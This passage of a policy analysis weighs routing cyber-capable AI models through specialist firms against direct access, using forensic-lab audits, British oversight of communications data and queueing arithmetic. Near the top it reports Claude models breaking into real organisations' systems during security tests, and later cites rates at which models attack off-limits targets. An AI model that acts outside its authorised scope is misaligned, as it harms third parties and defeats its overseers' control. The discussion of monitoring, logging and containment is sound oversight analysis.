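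Models have also caused harm that the specialists using them did not intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four times Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

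The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In all five incidents the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

The rough calculation leaves out accidents, which depend on how often people run the model and how well they set it up, not on how many people have access. Sending 20,000 jobs to 500 specialists instead of 15,000 direct users would reduce accidents only if the specialists made fewer mistakes per job. They probably would, although the partner that built the faulty tests was also a specialist.

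### The figures that would settle it

The most useful figures would be the number of confirmed misuse cases per operator per year under each arrangement and the number of organisations harmed in each case. Developers already have much of the data needed to calculate them. Anthropic and OpenAI know how many organisations they have approved, for which kind of access, and how many they have suspended. They could publish suspensions per 1,000 users separately for internal work, managed services and constrained products, without naming anyone.

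Estimating the misuse rate by waiting for cases would take a long time. If 500 operators went a year without a case, and the developer could be sure of noticing any misuse, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly rate was below about one in 167. At that rate, the intermediaries' headcount advantage in the example above disappears. Showing that the rate was below one in 5,000 would take 30 such years.

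The comparison would also need equal monitoring. Anthropic's data-retention exemptions for internal work might lead it to find more misuse among the firms only because it can see more of what they do.

Tests could give an answer much sooner. A developer could hire people to pose as hospitals and request tests on systems that belong to someone else, then count how many firms accept the job. The MIT researchers tested DNA companies in a similar way. The developer could also ask a few operators, with their managers' knowledge, to run a harmless but unauthorised job, and measure how long the firm's auditors take to notice. Running the same tests at organisations with direct access would let measurements replace two of the invented numbers, the share of fraudulent requests that get through and the chance that a bad operator escapes notice.

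## Whether small units are better supervised

Part of the case for intermediaries is that a few firms are easier to watch than thousands of hospitals, so a dishonest or careless operator would be noticed sooner and do less damage. Forensic science is a good test of this because some police forces use both specialists and self-service machines, sometimes in the same building.

### Laboratories and self-service kiosks at the FBI

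The FBI runs regional computer forensic laboratories together with state and local police. An officer who has seized a phone can submit it to a laboratory, where a certified examiner extracts the data. This resembles a managed service. The officer can also copy the phone's contents at a self-service kiosk, which resembles direct access. Examiners train for about a year before they handle a full examination, while kiosk users take a single one-hour course.

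The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Philadelphia Regional Computer Forensic Laboratory* (2015) found that before May 2012 the laboratory had no controls to stop people using its kiosks for private purposes. An officer could have used one to search a partner's phone, or to search a suspect's phone without legal authority.

From that month, users had to sign a form confirming that they had authority for the search. The auditors checked 25 kiosk visits. Four of the 17 they took from the visitors' log had no matching form, and one of the eight forms they checked had no matching log entry. Officers clearly sometimes skipped the paperwork, but nobody can tell how often. The FBI had no central record of kiosk use, and the laboratory's own count included trainees practising on their own phones. The auditors found no evidence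 of misuse, but with such poor records they could easily have missed it.

The laboratory kept better records of its own cases. When the auditors compared 50 randomly chosen requests with the case files, they found only minor discrepancies. The published totals were less reliable. The programme's annual report listed 477 examinations for Philadelphia in the 2011 fiscal year, but the FBI's database showed 321.

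The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's New Jersey Regional Computer Forensic Laboratory* (2016) found similar weaknesses. Officers had to certify on the kiosk form that they had legal authority but not say what it was, so the auditors couldn't check it. Users had failed to sign the training declaration on 77 of 301 forms. When several officers arrived for one appointment, staff assumed that they were all working on the same case. Having the examiner on duty keep the cables did work, because nobody could connect a phone without the examiner knowing.

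Since the 2012 fiscal year, New Jersey's governing board had required officers to try the kiosk before sending a phone to the laboratory, which made the less supervised route the normal one. The FBI later introduced an electronic form on which every kiosk user must state what type of legal authority they have.

Electronic records can fail too. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Intermountain West Regional Computer Forensics Laboratory* (2020) describes a kiosk in Montana whose software crashed in August 2019. Staff unknowingly installed a newer version, and the kiosk stopped recording who used it. The laboratory had fixed the fault by October, but the FBI didn't know whether other kiosks had the same fault, because nobody tracked the updates.

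According to the same audit, laboratory staff don't accept an examination request that lacks information such as the legal authority, while the kiosk lets an officer continue once he ticks a box to say that he has the authority.

Self-service can be well run, however. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Western New York Regional Computer Forensics Laboratory* (2020) found appropriate kiosk controls in Buffalo. But the laboratory itself had operated for 13 years without the outside accreditation that the FBI expects. It had gone through four directors since 2015, and none of its earlier directors had applied for it.

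Taken together, the audits favour laboratories only moderately. The auditors checked whether the laboratories kept accurate records, but they did not check whether any examiner had searched a phone for private reasons.

### One channel for phone records in Britain

Britain has a much larger system of this kind for communications data, which covers who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A detective who wants this data normally goes through a single point of contact, an accredited specialist who acts as an intermediary between investigators and the phone and internet companies.

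The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* quotes an earlier version of the official code on this role. Under that code, specialists had to complete a training course before accreditation. Their duties included warning of unintended consequences, assuring the company that a request was authentic and lawful, and checking that the company had supplied the right data. Organisations without an accredited specialist were not to acquire the data.

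An independent office then reviews most requests and decides whether each is necessary and proportionate. Since March 2024 it has been part of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects how public bodies use covert powers. National-security requests and the most urgent ones can be handled differently.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 1,730 reportable errors, which are mistakes that led to the disclosure of data. They amounted to 0.5 per cent of the 345,567 authorisations that year. The table covers all but seven of the errors.

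| Type of error | Investigator | Single point of contact | Phone, internet or postal company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, account or address | 405 | 226 | 95 |
| Wrong date or time | 56 | 349 | 65 |
| No legal authority for the data | 87 | 207 | 0 |
| Too much data, or none | 0 | 0 | 194 |
| Other | 10 | 23 | 6 |
| Total | 558 | 805 | 360 |

The specialists made more of these errors than the investigators did, but each specialist handles far more requests. The investigators' 558 errors are more worrying, because a specialist could have caught each one but didn't.

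Few of the errors did serious harm. IPCO investigated nine, in which police went to the wrong address while trying to help someone in crisis, and judged none serious. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* lists two confirmed serious errors for the year before, across all the powers IPCO oversees. One of these errors led to a wrongful arrest.

The independent office rejected only 65 applications in 2024, about one in every 4,900 decisions. The specialists may have already removed the bad requests, or the office may approve nearly everything. But the reviewers were evidently reading the applications, because they sent back 29,129 for more work, about one decision in eleven. The most common reason was that the applicant hadn't shown that the data was necessary.

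Because most requests pass through one office, its staff can also spot habits that no single police force would notice. By April 2024, applicants were marking a quarter of their requests as urgent, more than double the share in 2019, and inspectors found that some were misusing the label. IPCO raised this with them, and the share fell to 18 per cent by November.

This evidence doesn't prove that specialists make fewer mistakes than detectives who approach the companies themselves, because Britain has no such detectives to compare them with. A rising error count can also reflect better checking. MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, reported 113 errors in its use of bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43, after it began auditing staff more strictly. Most were typing mistakes. But IPCO can at least calculate an error rate, which the FBI couldn't do for its kiosks.

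### Dookhan and Woods

Error reports mostly capture honest mistakes, because a specialist who is cheating won't report herself.

Annie Dookhan began testing suspected drugs at a Massachusetts state laboratory in Boston in 2003. She later admitted to identifying some samples by sight instead of testing them, and to contaminating others to get the result she wanted. Colleagues noticed that she reported far more tests than anyone else. A supervisor reviewed her paperwork in 2010 but retested none of her samples. Managers took her off testing only in 2011, when they learned she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out. She told investigators she had been cutting corners for two or three years. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases that had relied on her work.

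Yvonne Woods analysed DNA for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years. The bureau's internal inquiry found that she had deleted and altered data, which hid signs of contamination and let her skip further tests. Colleagues had questioned her work in 2014 and again in 2018, when managers temporarily removed her from casework. The bureau discovered the problem in September 2023, when an intern working on a research project noticed missing data. It first traced the manipulation back to 2008 and later extended its search to her whole career. By early 2025 it had counted more than 1,000 affected cases, and prosecutors had charged her with over 100 felonies.

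A detective who mishandles phones at a kiosk spoils his own cases, whereas Dookhan and Woods each affected cases from many police forces. Their colleagues were well placed to notice problems and did report concerns, but the managers they reported to benefited from the analysts' high output and relied too much on paperwork the analysts had prepared themselves.

A very small unit may be even worse. Sonja Farak was one of about four people at another Massachusetts drug laboratory, in Amherst. She took drugs from the laboratory and used them, often at work, for around eight years before her arrest in 2013.

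### Independence and blind tests

In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies recommended taking public forensic laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors. An analyst who works for the police may feel pressure to help their case, and a police chief may prefer to spend money on patrol cars rather than on the lab.

Independence from law enforcement probably wouldn't have stopped Dookhan, because her laboratory already belonged to the state's public health department. She still exchanged friendly emails with prosecutors, one of whom resigned when the emails became public. Massachusetts then gave the laboratory's work to the state police, the opposite of what the committee had recommended. Woods did work for a law-enforcement agency, but her supervisors' main failure was not checking her raw data.

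Blind testing addresses that failure more directly. In an ordinary proficiency test, analysts know that the sample is a test and can take extra care with it. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over the city police laboratory's work in 2014, began slipping made-up samples into normal casework in 2015. By 2018 it had submitted 973. Analysts had completed 901 of these and recognised only 51 as tests. In around 50 blind firearms cases up to mid-2021, examiners declared no false matches or false exclusions, but they called many comparisons inconclusive.

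The choice of blind samples matters. Dookhan's guesses were probably right most of the time, because police officers usually have a good idea of what they have seized. A blind sample of real cocaine might therefore never have exposed her, but a harmless powder could have. If she had skipped half her tests and guessed "cocaine" whenever she did, and one in four blind samples had been harmless, each blind sample would have had a one-in-eight chance of catching her. Twenty of them would have had a 93 per cent chance.

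A developer could test security firms in the same way if some clients agreed to help. The regional hospital would order an ordinary break-in test on a copy of its record system planted with known weaknesses, including some that the model tends to miss. The copy should also contain harmless features that the model tends to report as flaws. A firm that passed on the model's output without reviewing it would then fail, even if its paperwork described a careful review.

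### How much the examiner should know

Houston can disguise its test samples because separate staff receive the requests and pass them on, so examiners don't normally deal with detectives. This also helps shield examiners from irrelevant facts, which can change an expert's judgement.

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from the case in which the FBI had matched the wrong man to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called the same prints a match. Five examiners are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, but these examiners were experienced.

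Someone at an intermediary needs background on a job to decide whether to accept it. A security firm, for example, must know who the client is, why it wants the test and who owns the system. But once work begins, some of those facts become harmful. If a hospital mentions that it is in a dispute with its software supplier and expects serious flaws, an operator may be too ready to believe a doubtful finding. Language models have a similar weakness, since they often go along with suggestions in the prompt.

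The firm could have an intake officer read the contract and confirm the client's authority, then give the operator only the list of permitted systems, the questions to answer and any risks to patients.

Dividing the work has limits. A firm with three employees can't easily do it. Security testers also need more context than someone comparing fingerprints, because testing a hospital's systems requires understanding how the hospital uses them. In biology, an experiment's purpose may reveal its danger, so the operator may need to know that purpose throughout.

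### Keeping logs and reviewing flags

AI developers have an advantage over laboratory managers because prompts and answers pass through the developers' servers. An operator can't alter the developer's copy as Woods altered her data. But each record still has to identify a person. The director suggested that a group of officers might have arrived together at the Philadelphia kiosk and only one signed the form. A shared API key creates the same problem because it identifies a program but not the person using it. Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized Access customers to turn off such keys in its developer console.

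OpenAI's reduced refusals are off unless a user enables them for a given request, which should make it easier to separate requests that relied on special access from everyday ones.

Developers also have to decide how long to keep the records. Anthropic took until August 2026 to find one of its models' break-ins from the previous January, and a log kept for only a month would have been deleted by then. Woods's case suggests keeping some records for decades. But a permanent archive of security tests would list weaknesses that thieves could exploit. A sensible compromise would be to delete the full text after a year or two and keep a short record of who ran the model, for which client and against which systems.

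Software can flag suspicious sessions, but a person has to decide whether they are misuse, because an authorised break-in test looks much like a crime. Suppose four of the 20,000 jobs in the earlier example are misuse, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of honest jobs. Reviewers would see about 200 false alarms and three or four real cases a year. To tell the two apart, reviewers would need the client's contract, which the firm holds. The firm's managers could check it quickly, but they have the same reason to clear a productive operator that Dookhan's managers had, so a reviewer outside the firm should make the decision.

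Privacy makes such reviews harder. A test of the hospital's record system could put patients' details into the log, and the hospital may not want the developer's staff to read them. Automated checks can in principle scan the text for misuse without anyone reading or keeping it. OpenAI uses separate checks, called Private Safety Processing, for GPT-6 Cyber projects that have zero data retention. But if the text is deleted, a reviewer can't see what caused a flag, and an auditor can't look for cases that the software missed.

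Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in their own cloud storage. This would preserve the evidence, but the organisation being supervised would hold it. The safeguard would be much weaker if that organisation's administrators could delete entries.

### Clients the developer can't see

An intermediary can also hide who requested the work. A developer knows when a hospital is using the model through its own account. If a security firm does the work instead, the developer sees only the firm's account and can't tell a job for a real hospital from a job for a criminal posing as one. Using intermediaries therefore gives the developer fewer operators to watch but less information about their clients.

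Anthropic's list of what to prepare for a managed-service application doesn't include customers' names. Anthropic approves the service, and the firm then chooses its customers.

A British housing ministry case from 2022 and 2023 shows how little each party may know when work passes through several layers of intermediaries. The ministry hired outside contractors to help investigate building owners who had failed to remove unsafe cladding. The contractors used go-betweens, who used a cover story to get information from 17 people. According to IPCO, neither the go-betweens nor their sources knew that the client was a government department. The ministry, which had no procedures for authorising covert work, received only a sanitised summary. IPCO had to interview the contractors to find out what had happened.

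A developer could reduce the problem by requiring a job number for every session and, for each number, proof of the client's identity and authority. Clients who want confidentiality could give their details to an independent auditor instead. Anthropic already lets administrators assign special access to separate workspaces in its console, so a firm could set up a workspace for each client and keep their records separate.

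### Supervising the model

Staff also have to keep the model within the agreed systems. In OpenAI's test with off-limits targets, GPT-5.6-Cyber had a failure rate of 5.51 per cent and GPT-6 Cyber had one of 0.07 per cent. If each of 20,000 jobs a year were a single run under the same conditions, GPT-5.6-Cyber would attack about 1,100 off-limits systems a year and GPT-6 Cyber would attack 14.

Real jobs rarely contain such obvious temptations, which would lower the numbers, but one job may involve many runs, which would raise them. The clean result with OpenAI's safety instructions is encouraging but doesn't establish that the rate is zero. If the model strayed once in 10,000 runs on average, there would be about a three in four chance that it never strayed in a test of 3,000 runs.

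Rare failures are also hard for people to catch. An operator watching GPT-6 Cyber under the test conditions would see about one failure in 1,400 runs, and few people stay alert for that long. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a related difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. It stayed within authorised boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledged that it is much harder to monitor.

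It would be safer for a firm to follow the New Jersey examiner who kept the cables, and run the model on a network from which it can reach only the systems named in the contract. A mistake by the model then couldn't affect other systems. Somebody must test the barrier before each job, because Anthropic's models broke into real organisations after a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

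### An audit to settle the question

An auditor could compare the two arrangements by randomly sampling sessions from hospitals with direct access and from security firms that serve similar hospitals. Both groups would have to keep full logs for the period. For each session, the auditor would look for a written authorisation that names the client and the permitted systems, then check whether the operator and the model kept to it. If either hadn't, the auditor would record how long it took anyone to notice.

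If 5 per cent of sessions at hospitals and 2 per cent at firms lacked proper authorisation, the auditor would need about 600 sessions from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Philadelphia auditors had 25 visits. The sessions should also come from many firms, because 600 from a single firm would mostly reflect that firm's habits.

The auditor must be able to choose which records it inspects. In July 2024 the British foreign secretary refused to show IPCO some documents. No public authority had refused before, and IPCO obtained the documents in September only after making a formal request under its legal powers. An auditor of AI firms has no comparable powers, so developers would need to make full access a condition of approval.

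Dookhan's supervisor found nothing wrong in her paperwork, so the audit should also give hospital teams and security firms test jobs disguised as real ones, with planted weaknesses and decoys that are off limits. If the firms had better records but did no better on these jobs, concentrating the work would have made it easier to document but no more trustworthy.

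## Delays and lost work when few units serve many requesters

Checking a client's authority, keeping case files separate and having a colleague repeat a test all take time. When a few firms do this for thousands of hospitals, requests start to queue. While a hospital waits for its report, any weakness the report would describe remains.

### Why a unit clogs before it is full

Suppose a security firm can handle ten jobs a week on average and receives eight. Backlogs will still form, because requests don't arrive evenly and some jobs take much longer than others. The staff can't save spare hours from a quiet week for later, and after a rush the firm has only two jobs' worth of spare capacity a week to clear the backlog. The closer demand gets to capacity, the longer each backlog lasts and the more likely another rush will arrive before it clears.

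The simplest queue formula gives the mean time between a request and its finished result:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests the firm can handle per week and λ is the number that arrive. For a firm that can handle ten:

| Requests arriving per week (λ) | Share of the time the firm is busy | Mean time to a result (W) | Average number of unfinished requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a week | 4 |
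| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |

From the top row to the bottom, demand rises by less than a quarter, but the time to a result rises twentyfold. The work itself takes a tenth of a week in every row, and the rest of that time is waiting.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that job lengths vary at random, with many short jobs and a few very long ones, and that one team does one job at a time, in order of arrival, with no requester giving up. The result is a long-run average. Real firms differ from this in several ways. If every job took the same time, for example, the ten-week figure would fall to about five, but the wait would still rise steeply near full capacity. If requests arrive as fast as the firm can handle them, or faster, the line keeps growing.

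### Backlogs in forensic science

Crime laboratories have had this problem for decades. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) gives the newest national count for the United States. At the end of 2020, laboratories had a backlog of 126,100 requests to screen or DNA-test biological evidence from criminal cases, counting only requests still unfinished after 30 days. They received 339,000 such requests that year and completed 318,000. The backlog was 17 per cent larger than in 2014, although some laboratories had suspended work during the Covid-19 pandemic.

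More recent figures come from Project FORESIGHT, a West Virginia University scheme that compares laboratories' costs and speed. In *Project FORESIGHT Annual Report, 2024-2025* (Speaker, 2026), the median laboratory took 125 days to report on DNA casework after receiving the first item, and a quarter of laboratories took 249 days or more. The figures cover only participating laboratories, so they don't measure the national backlog.

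Forensic Magazine's *Report Stresses Need for More Crime Labs as Demand Climbs* reports that the turnaround for biological evidence from violent crimes in Tennessee's laboratories rose from 25 weeks in January 2022 to 38 weeks in January 2025. Demand for forensic biology tests rose by only 7 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The formula predicts this pattern for a laboratory near capacity, though losing staff could have had the same effect.

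British police have a similar backlog of phones and computers. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination in 2022, and its count omitted some devices (HMICFRS's *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics*). No newer national count seems to exist. In October 2025, a Home Office minister told Parliament only that waiting times vary considerably and that forces always put urgent requests first (Parallel Parliament's *Police*, 2025).

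Extra money has helped less than one might expect. Between 2004 and early 2019 the US Justice Department awarded nearly $1 billion in grants to expand DNA laboratories and reduce their backlogs. GAO's *DNA Evidence* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, found that laboratories completed more requests over time. Even so, the backlog rose from about 91,000 in 2011 to about 169,000 in 2017, and the average turnaround stayed at around 150 days. (Brooks used a different survey, so the lower figure for 2020 doesn't show that the backlog later fell.)

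Demand grew because better methods let analysts get DNA from objects that someone had merely touched, police reopened old cases, and at least 27 states passed laws requiring police to submit sexual assault kits for testing. Faster service may also have increased demand. GAO cites preliminary results from Project FORESIGHT suggesting that laboratories that cut their turnaround times may receive more work, which some laboratories had also noticed, but it does not estimate how much more.

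The formula shows how this could hide the benefit of a grant. Suppose a laboratory receives 9.9 requests a week and uses a grant to raise its weekly capacity from 10 to 11. The time to a result falls from ten weeks to less than one. If the faster service then attracts one more request a week, the time goes back up to ten weeks. The laboratory now completes an extra case every week, but a police officer waiting for a report would see no improvement.

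Some laboratories did much better than average. Of the 82 grant recipients with complete data, 22 reduced their backlogs between 2011 and 2017. The Louisiana state police laboratory used $750,000 in federal and state money to reorganise how it took in and processed cases. Its average turnaround fell from 291 days to 31, and its output roughly tripled, according to Promega's *Undermined*. Promega sells DNA-testing supplies and chose Louisiana as a success story, so other laboratories shouldn't count on the same gain. But the change was large enough to suggest that some queues come more from poor organisation than from a shortage of staff.

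US federal DNA grants fell from $130 million in 2023 to $120 million in each of the next two years, according to Route Fifty's *Forensic crime labs are buckling as new technology increases demand* (2025). In January 2026, the British government announced £115 million for police AI and facial recognition, but a House of Lords committee had to ask how much of it would go to forensics (Computer Weekly).

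### What vetting cost biology

Biologists have faced paperwork as well as queues. After the 2001 attacks, the United States passed two laws that tightened control of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that someone might use as weapons. The laws restricted who could work with these agents and added many procedural steps.

In 2010 Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of the laws' effects. They collected papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws. They counted the papers, authors and newcomers to each field, mapped which organisations published together, and compared the number of papers with the research money awarded.

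Both fields grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and wider networks of collaborating organisations. But the laws restricted international collaboration, and the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold across the two pathogens (CMU Portugal). Researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

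The study can't show that the laws caused the whole increase. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, notes that the government raised funding for this research at the same time. New money often goes first into buildings and equipment, and later projects may be less productive than the best early ones. If funding had risen tenfold and the number of papers had doubled, 17 papers per $1 million would have become 3.4 even without new rules. The result is a reasonable warning that control can be expensive, but it doesn't measure the cost of vetting alone.

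*Pathogen Security*, a review of the select-agent rules for research on dangerous pathogens, cites a suggestion by Casadevall and Relman that such policies might also hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological threats.

The closest evidence for AI tools comes from Carter and Butchello's interviews with six organisations that control access to biological resources or have considered doing so.

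| Organisation | What it controls | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | A tool and data for disguising dangerous genetic sequences | Staff time to verify each user; expected legal fees |
| Small foundation | Biological datasets for training AI | Licences to suit each contributor; legal and hosting fees |
| US national laboratory working on biodefence | Data, design software and laboratory systems | Scientists' expectation of openness; no standard way to judge risk |
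| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases and AI models | Export controls; different rules for different kinds of data; users in many countries |
| Research funder that also builds tools | Databases and large biological models | Little guidance on matching safeguards to risks |
| US national laboratory modelling epidemics | A detailed model of how disease would spread in the United States | Shortage of computing power; few journals that accept results from a closed model |

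The epidemic laboratory runs something close to a managed service. A federal agency describes a scenario, and the laboratory's staff run the model and explain the results in a series of briefings. The laboratory had little trouble deciding whom to serve, because its government sponsor had told it to restrict access to federal agencies. Requests queued because of the computing power each full run needs, so vetting requesters faster would not have shortened the queue.

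The cases suggest that controlling access is hardest for small organisations. The national laboratories already had lawyers, computers and staff who check collaborators, while the small organisations had to find money for each. Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms and standard licence agreements to spread the cost. That is a decent argument for intermediaries in biology, since one well-equipped unit could serve many laboratories that can't afford their own controls. But the interviews don't include waiting times, so they can't show how quickly such a unit would work.

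### Waiting for approval

AI security work passes through three separate queues, for approval, checking and repair, and access rules affect each of them differently.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks. It says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand, but doesn't say how much longer. Specialized Access has no target. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while Anthropic finishes its review, so many can start some of their work immediately.

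A firm that wants to run break-in tests for clients also needs approval for its managed service, which adds about a week, so it would wait about three weeks even if Anthropic met both targets. But the regional hospital could avoid this queue by hiring a firm that already had approval.

Using intermediaries should make approval faster. Suppose a developer's reviewers can decide 50 applications a week. They would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 hospitals, but only two working days to review 20 security firms. But the hospitals would then have to wait for the firms. That wait matters more in the long run, because approval happens once, while a hospital needs new tests every time its systems change.

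### Thousands of findings and six firms

Project Glasswing has the clearest published record of a checking queue. Anthropic scans open-source software with its models and passes many of the findings to six outside security firms. The firms reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the software's maintainers. Figures on this work's progress by May come from Anthropic's first Glasswing update and from Openwall (2026), which preserved the early counts of reports and patches. The November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

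| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by specialists | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Specialists confirmed 1,094 of the flaws they had assessed by May as high or critical in severity.

Between the two dates, the models flagged about 640 new candidates a week, while specialists assessed at most about 200. These rates are rough, partly because the November count covers more of Anthropic's models. But the gap is so wide that the queue has no stable length, so the queue formula no longer applies. Even if Anthropic stopped scanning now, the firms would need about three years to assess the remaining candidates at 200 a week.

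Anthropic calls independent human review the "rate limiting step" and says a lack of capacity has kept many confirmed flaws from reaching maintainers. By November, maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through the outside firms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the total of 6,009 confirmed findings includes duplicates, which explain some of the difference.

The remaining 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' own request. This saves the specialists time but leaves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck, a security company, describes one project whose maintainer received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to challenge a confirmation rate of 94 per cent. But that rate covers only the findings that firms have reviewed,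 and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones, so the unreviewed findings may have a lower rate.

Organisations with direct access have moved faster on their own code. Within about a month, roughly 50 Glasswing partners reported finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. These partners' engineers already knew the code, so this is good evidence that sending everything through a handful of specialist firms would slow capable organisations. It doesn't show that a hospital with two part-time security staff would be faster with direct access.

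### Repairs

Access rules don't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix flaws. From May to November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week to open-source projects, and maintainers patched about 23 a week. By November they had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

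Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they can keep up. They were already under strain from other AI-generated reports, as the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably leaves out the flaws still unpatched.

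Companies fix vulnerabilities in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process.

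Delays at an intermediary matter less when the maintainer already has a backlog of repairs. If 50 reports are waiting, receiving the next one two weeks earlier may not get the problem fixed any sooner. The delay then does little harm unless the late report describes a much more serious problem than the others. But if a hospital's problem is a weak password that its staff could change in five minutes, each day of delay leaves the hospital exposed unnecessarily.

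### Ways to shorten the wait

Sorting requests by urgency helps the requesters whom delay would harm most. Suppose a fifth of the jobs are urgent at the firm that can handle 10 a week and receives 9.5. If the firm always starts urgent jobs first, they take about a day and a half on average, while routine jobs take about two and a half weeks, up from two. The overall average doesn't change, and the benefit disappears if every requester claims to be urgent.

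Ranking requests also takes work. Many of the 35 police forces that researchers studied in England and Wales use a scoring tool to rank requests for digital forensics. University of Exeter's *“Ineffective” organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations* reports that the tool gave examiners and officers extra tasks that affected how fast they worked. A model could do some of the ranking, but not perfectly. Of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and specialists then assessed, more than a third were less serious than rated or not real.

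Automation could help more with the checking itself. A program can rerun each crash hundreds of times and discard those that don't recur, leaving people to judge whether an attacker could use the rest. A firm could then handle more jobs without adding operators. But under Anthropic's review rule for managed services, people would still limit the pace.

Moving routine work to constrained products reduces the number of requests that reach the firm. If three in ten of its 9.5 weekly requests went to a product like Claude Security, the mean time to a result would fall from two weeks to about two days. The firm would probably lose its easiest jobs, though, and if it could handle only eight of the harder ones a week, the mean would be about five days, still much less than two weeks.

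Partners can also cut demand by sharing what they find, so that several banks don't order the same test. Glasswing partners originally had to keep findings inside the programme, but Anthropic has relaxed that rule (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Large US banks passed findings on to community and regional banks that had no access to the model.

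Licensing more units greatly shortens delays if the new units bring new staff. With 9.9 requests a week, adding a second firm of the same size cuts the mean turnaround time from ten weeks to less than a day and a half. Splitting the existing staff into two firms would double it to 20 weeks, because one firm could sit idle while the other had a queue. New staff may be hard to find. US crime laboratories had about 1,500 vacancies and 15,600 filled full-time posts in 2020, and security firms also compete for scarce specialists.

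Extra units add operators, which seems to raise the risk of misuse only slightly. In the earlier hypothetical example, 20 firms produced one bad operator every ten years. Forty firms would produce one every five years, compared with three a year under direct access. A developer worried about misuse could therefore license enough firms to leave them all with spare capacity. The firms may resist because they earn nothing from idle staff, so the developer might have to set a maximum waiting time, or somebody might have to pay for the idle time.

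### When delay costs more than restriction saves

The same hypothetical example gives a rough break-even point. Well-run firms reduced the expected harm from misuse by 15 units a year, where one unit is the harm to one organisation whose weak points a bad operator knows. Suppose an attack on a waiting hospital also costs one unit. The firms handled 20,000 jobs a year, so delay cancels the benefit when:

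20,000 × extra weeks of waiting × weekly chance of a preventable attack = 15

If intermediaries add two weeks to each job, they do more harm than good once the weekly chance of an attack that a prompt result would have stopped exceeds about one in 2,700. The threshold is about one in 670 for a delay of half a week and about one in 13,000 for ten weeks. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows which real numbers would matter. It leaves out requesters who stop waiting and use another tool.

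Developers could measure waiting times by recording when each organisation asked for help, received a result and finished the repair, and comparing similar hospitals with and without direct access. They should publish the slowest tenth of cases as well as the average, since a few very long waits may cause most of the harm. The chance of a preventable attack is harder to estimate. Investigators of a break-in could check whether the victim had already requested a test, and whether the flaw was waiting in a queue at the time. In biology, the equivalent would be to repeat Dias's comparison using an unregulated pathogen that had a similar rise in funding.

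An experiment would give better evidence. Anthropic already has more applicants for Red Team Access than it can review on time. It could draw lots to decide which of several equally qualified organisations to review first. Three months later, it could count how many serious flaws each group had repaired and how many break-ins each had suffered. If the group reviewed first had repaired many more flaws and suffered far fewer break-ins, the delay in review would be reducing safety. If the two groups had similar results, the hold-up would probably be in the repairs.

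## Whether restriction drives people to other tools

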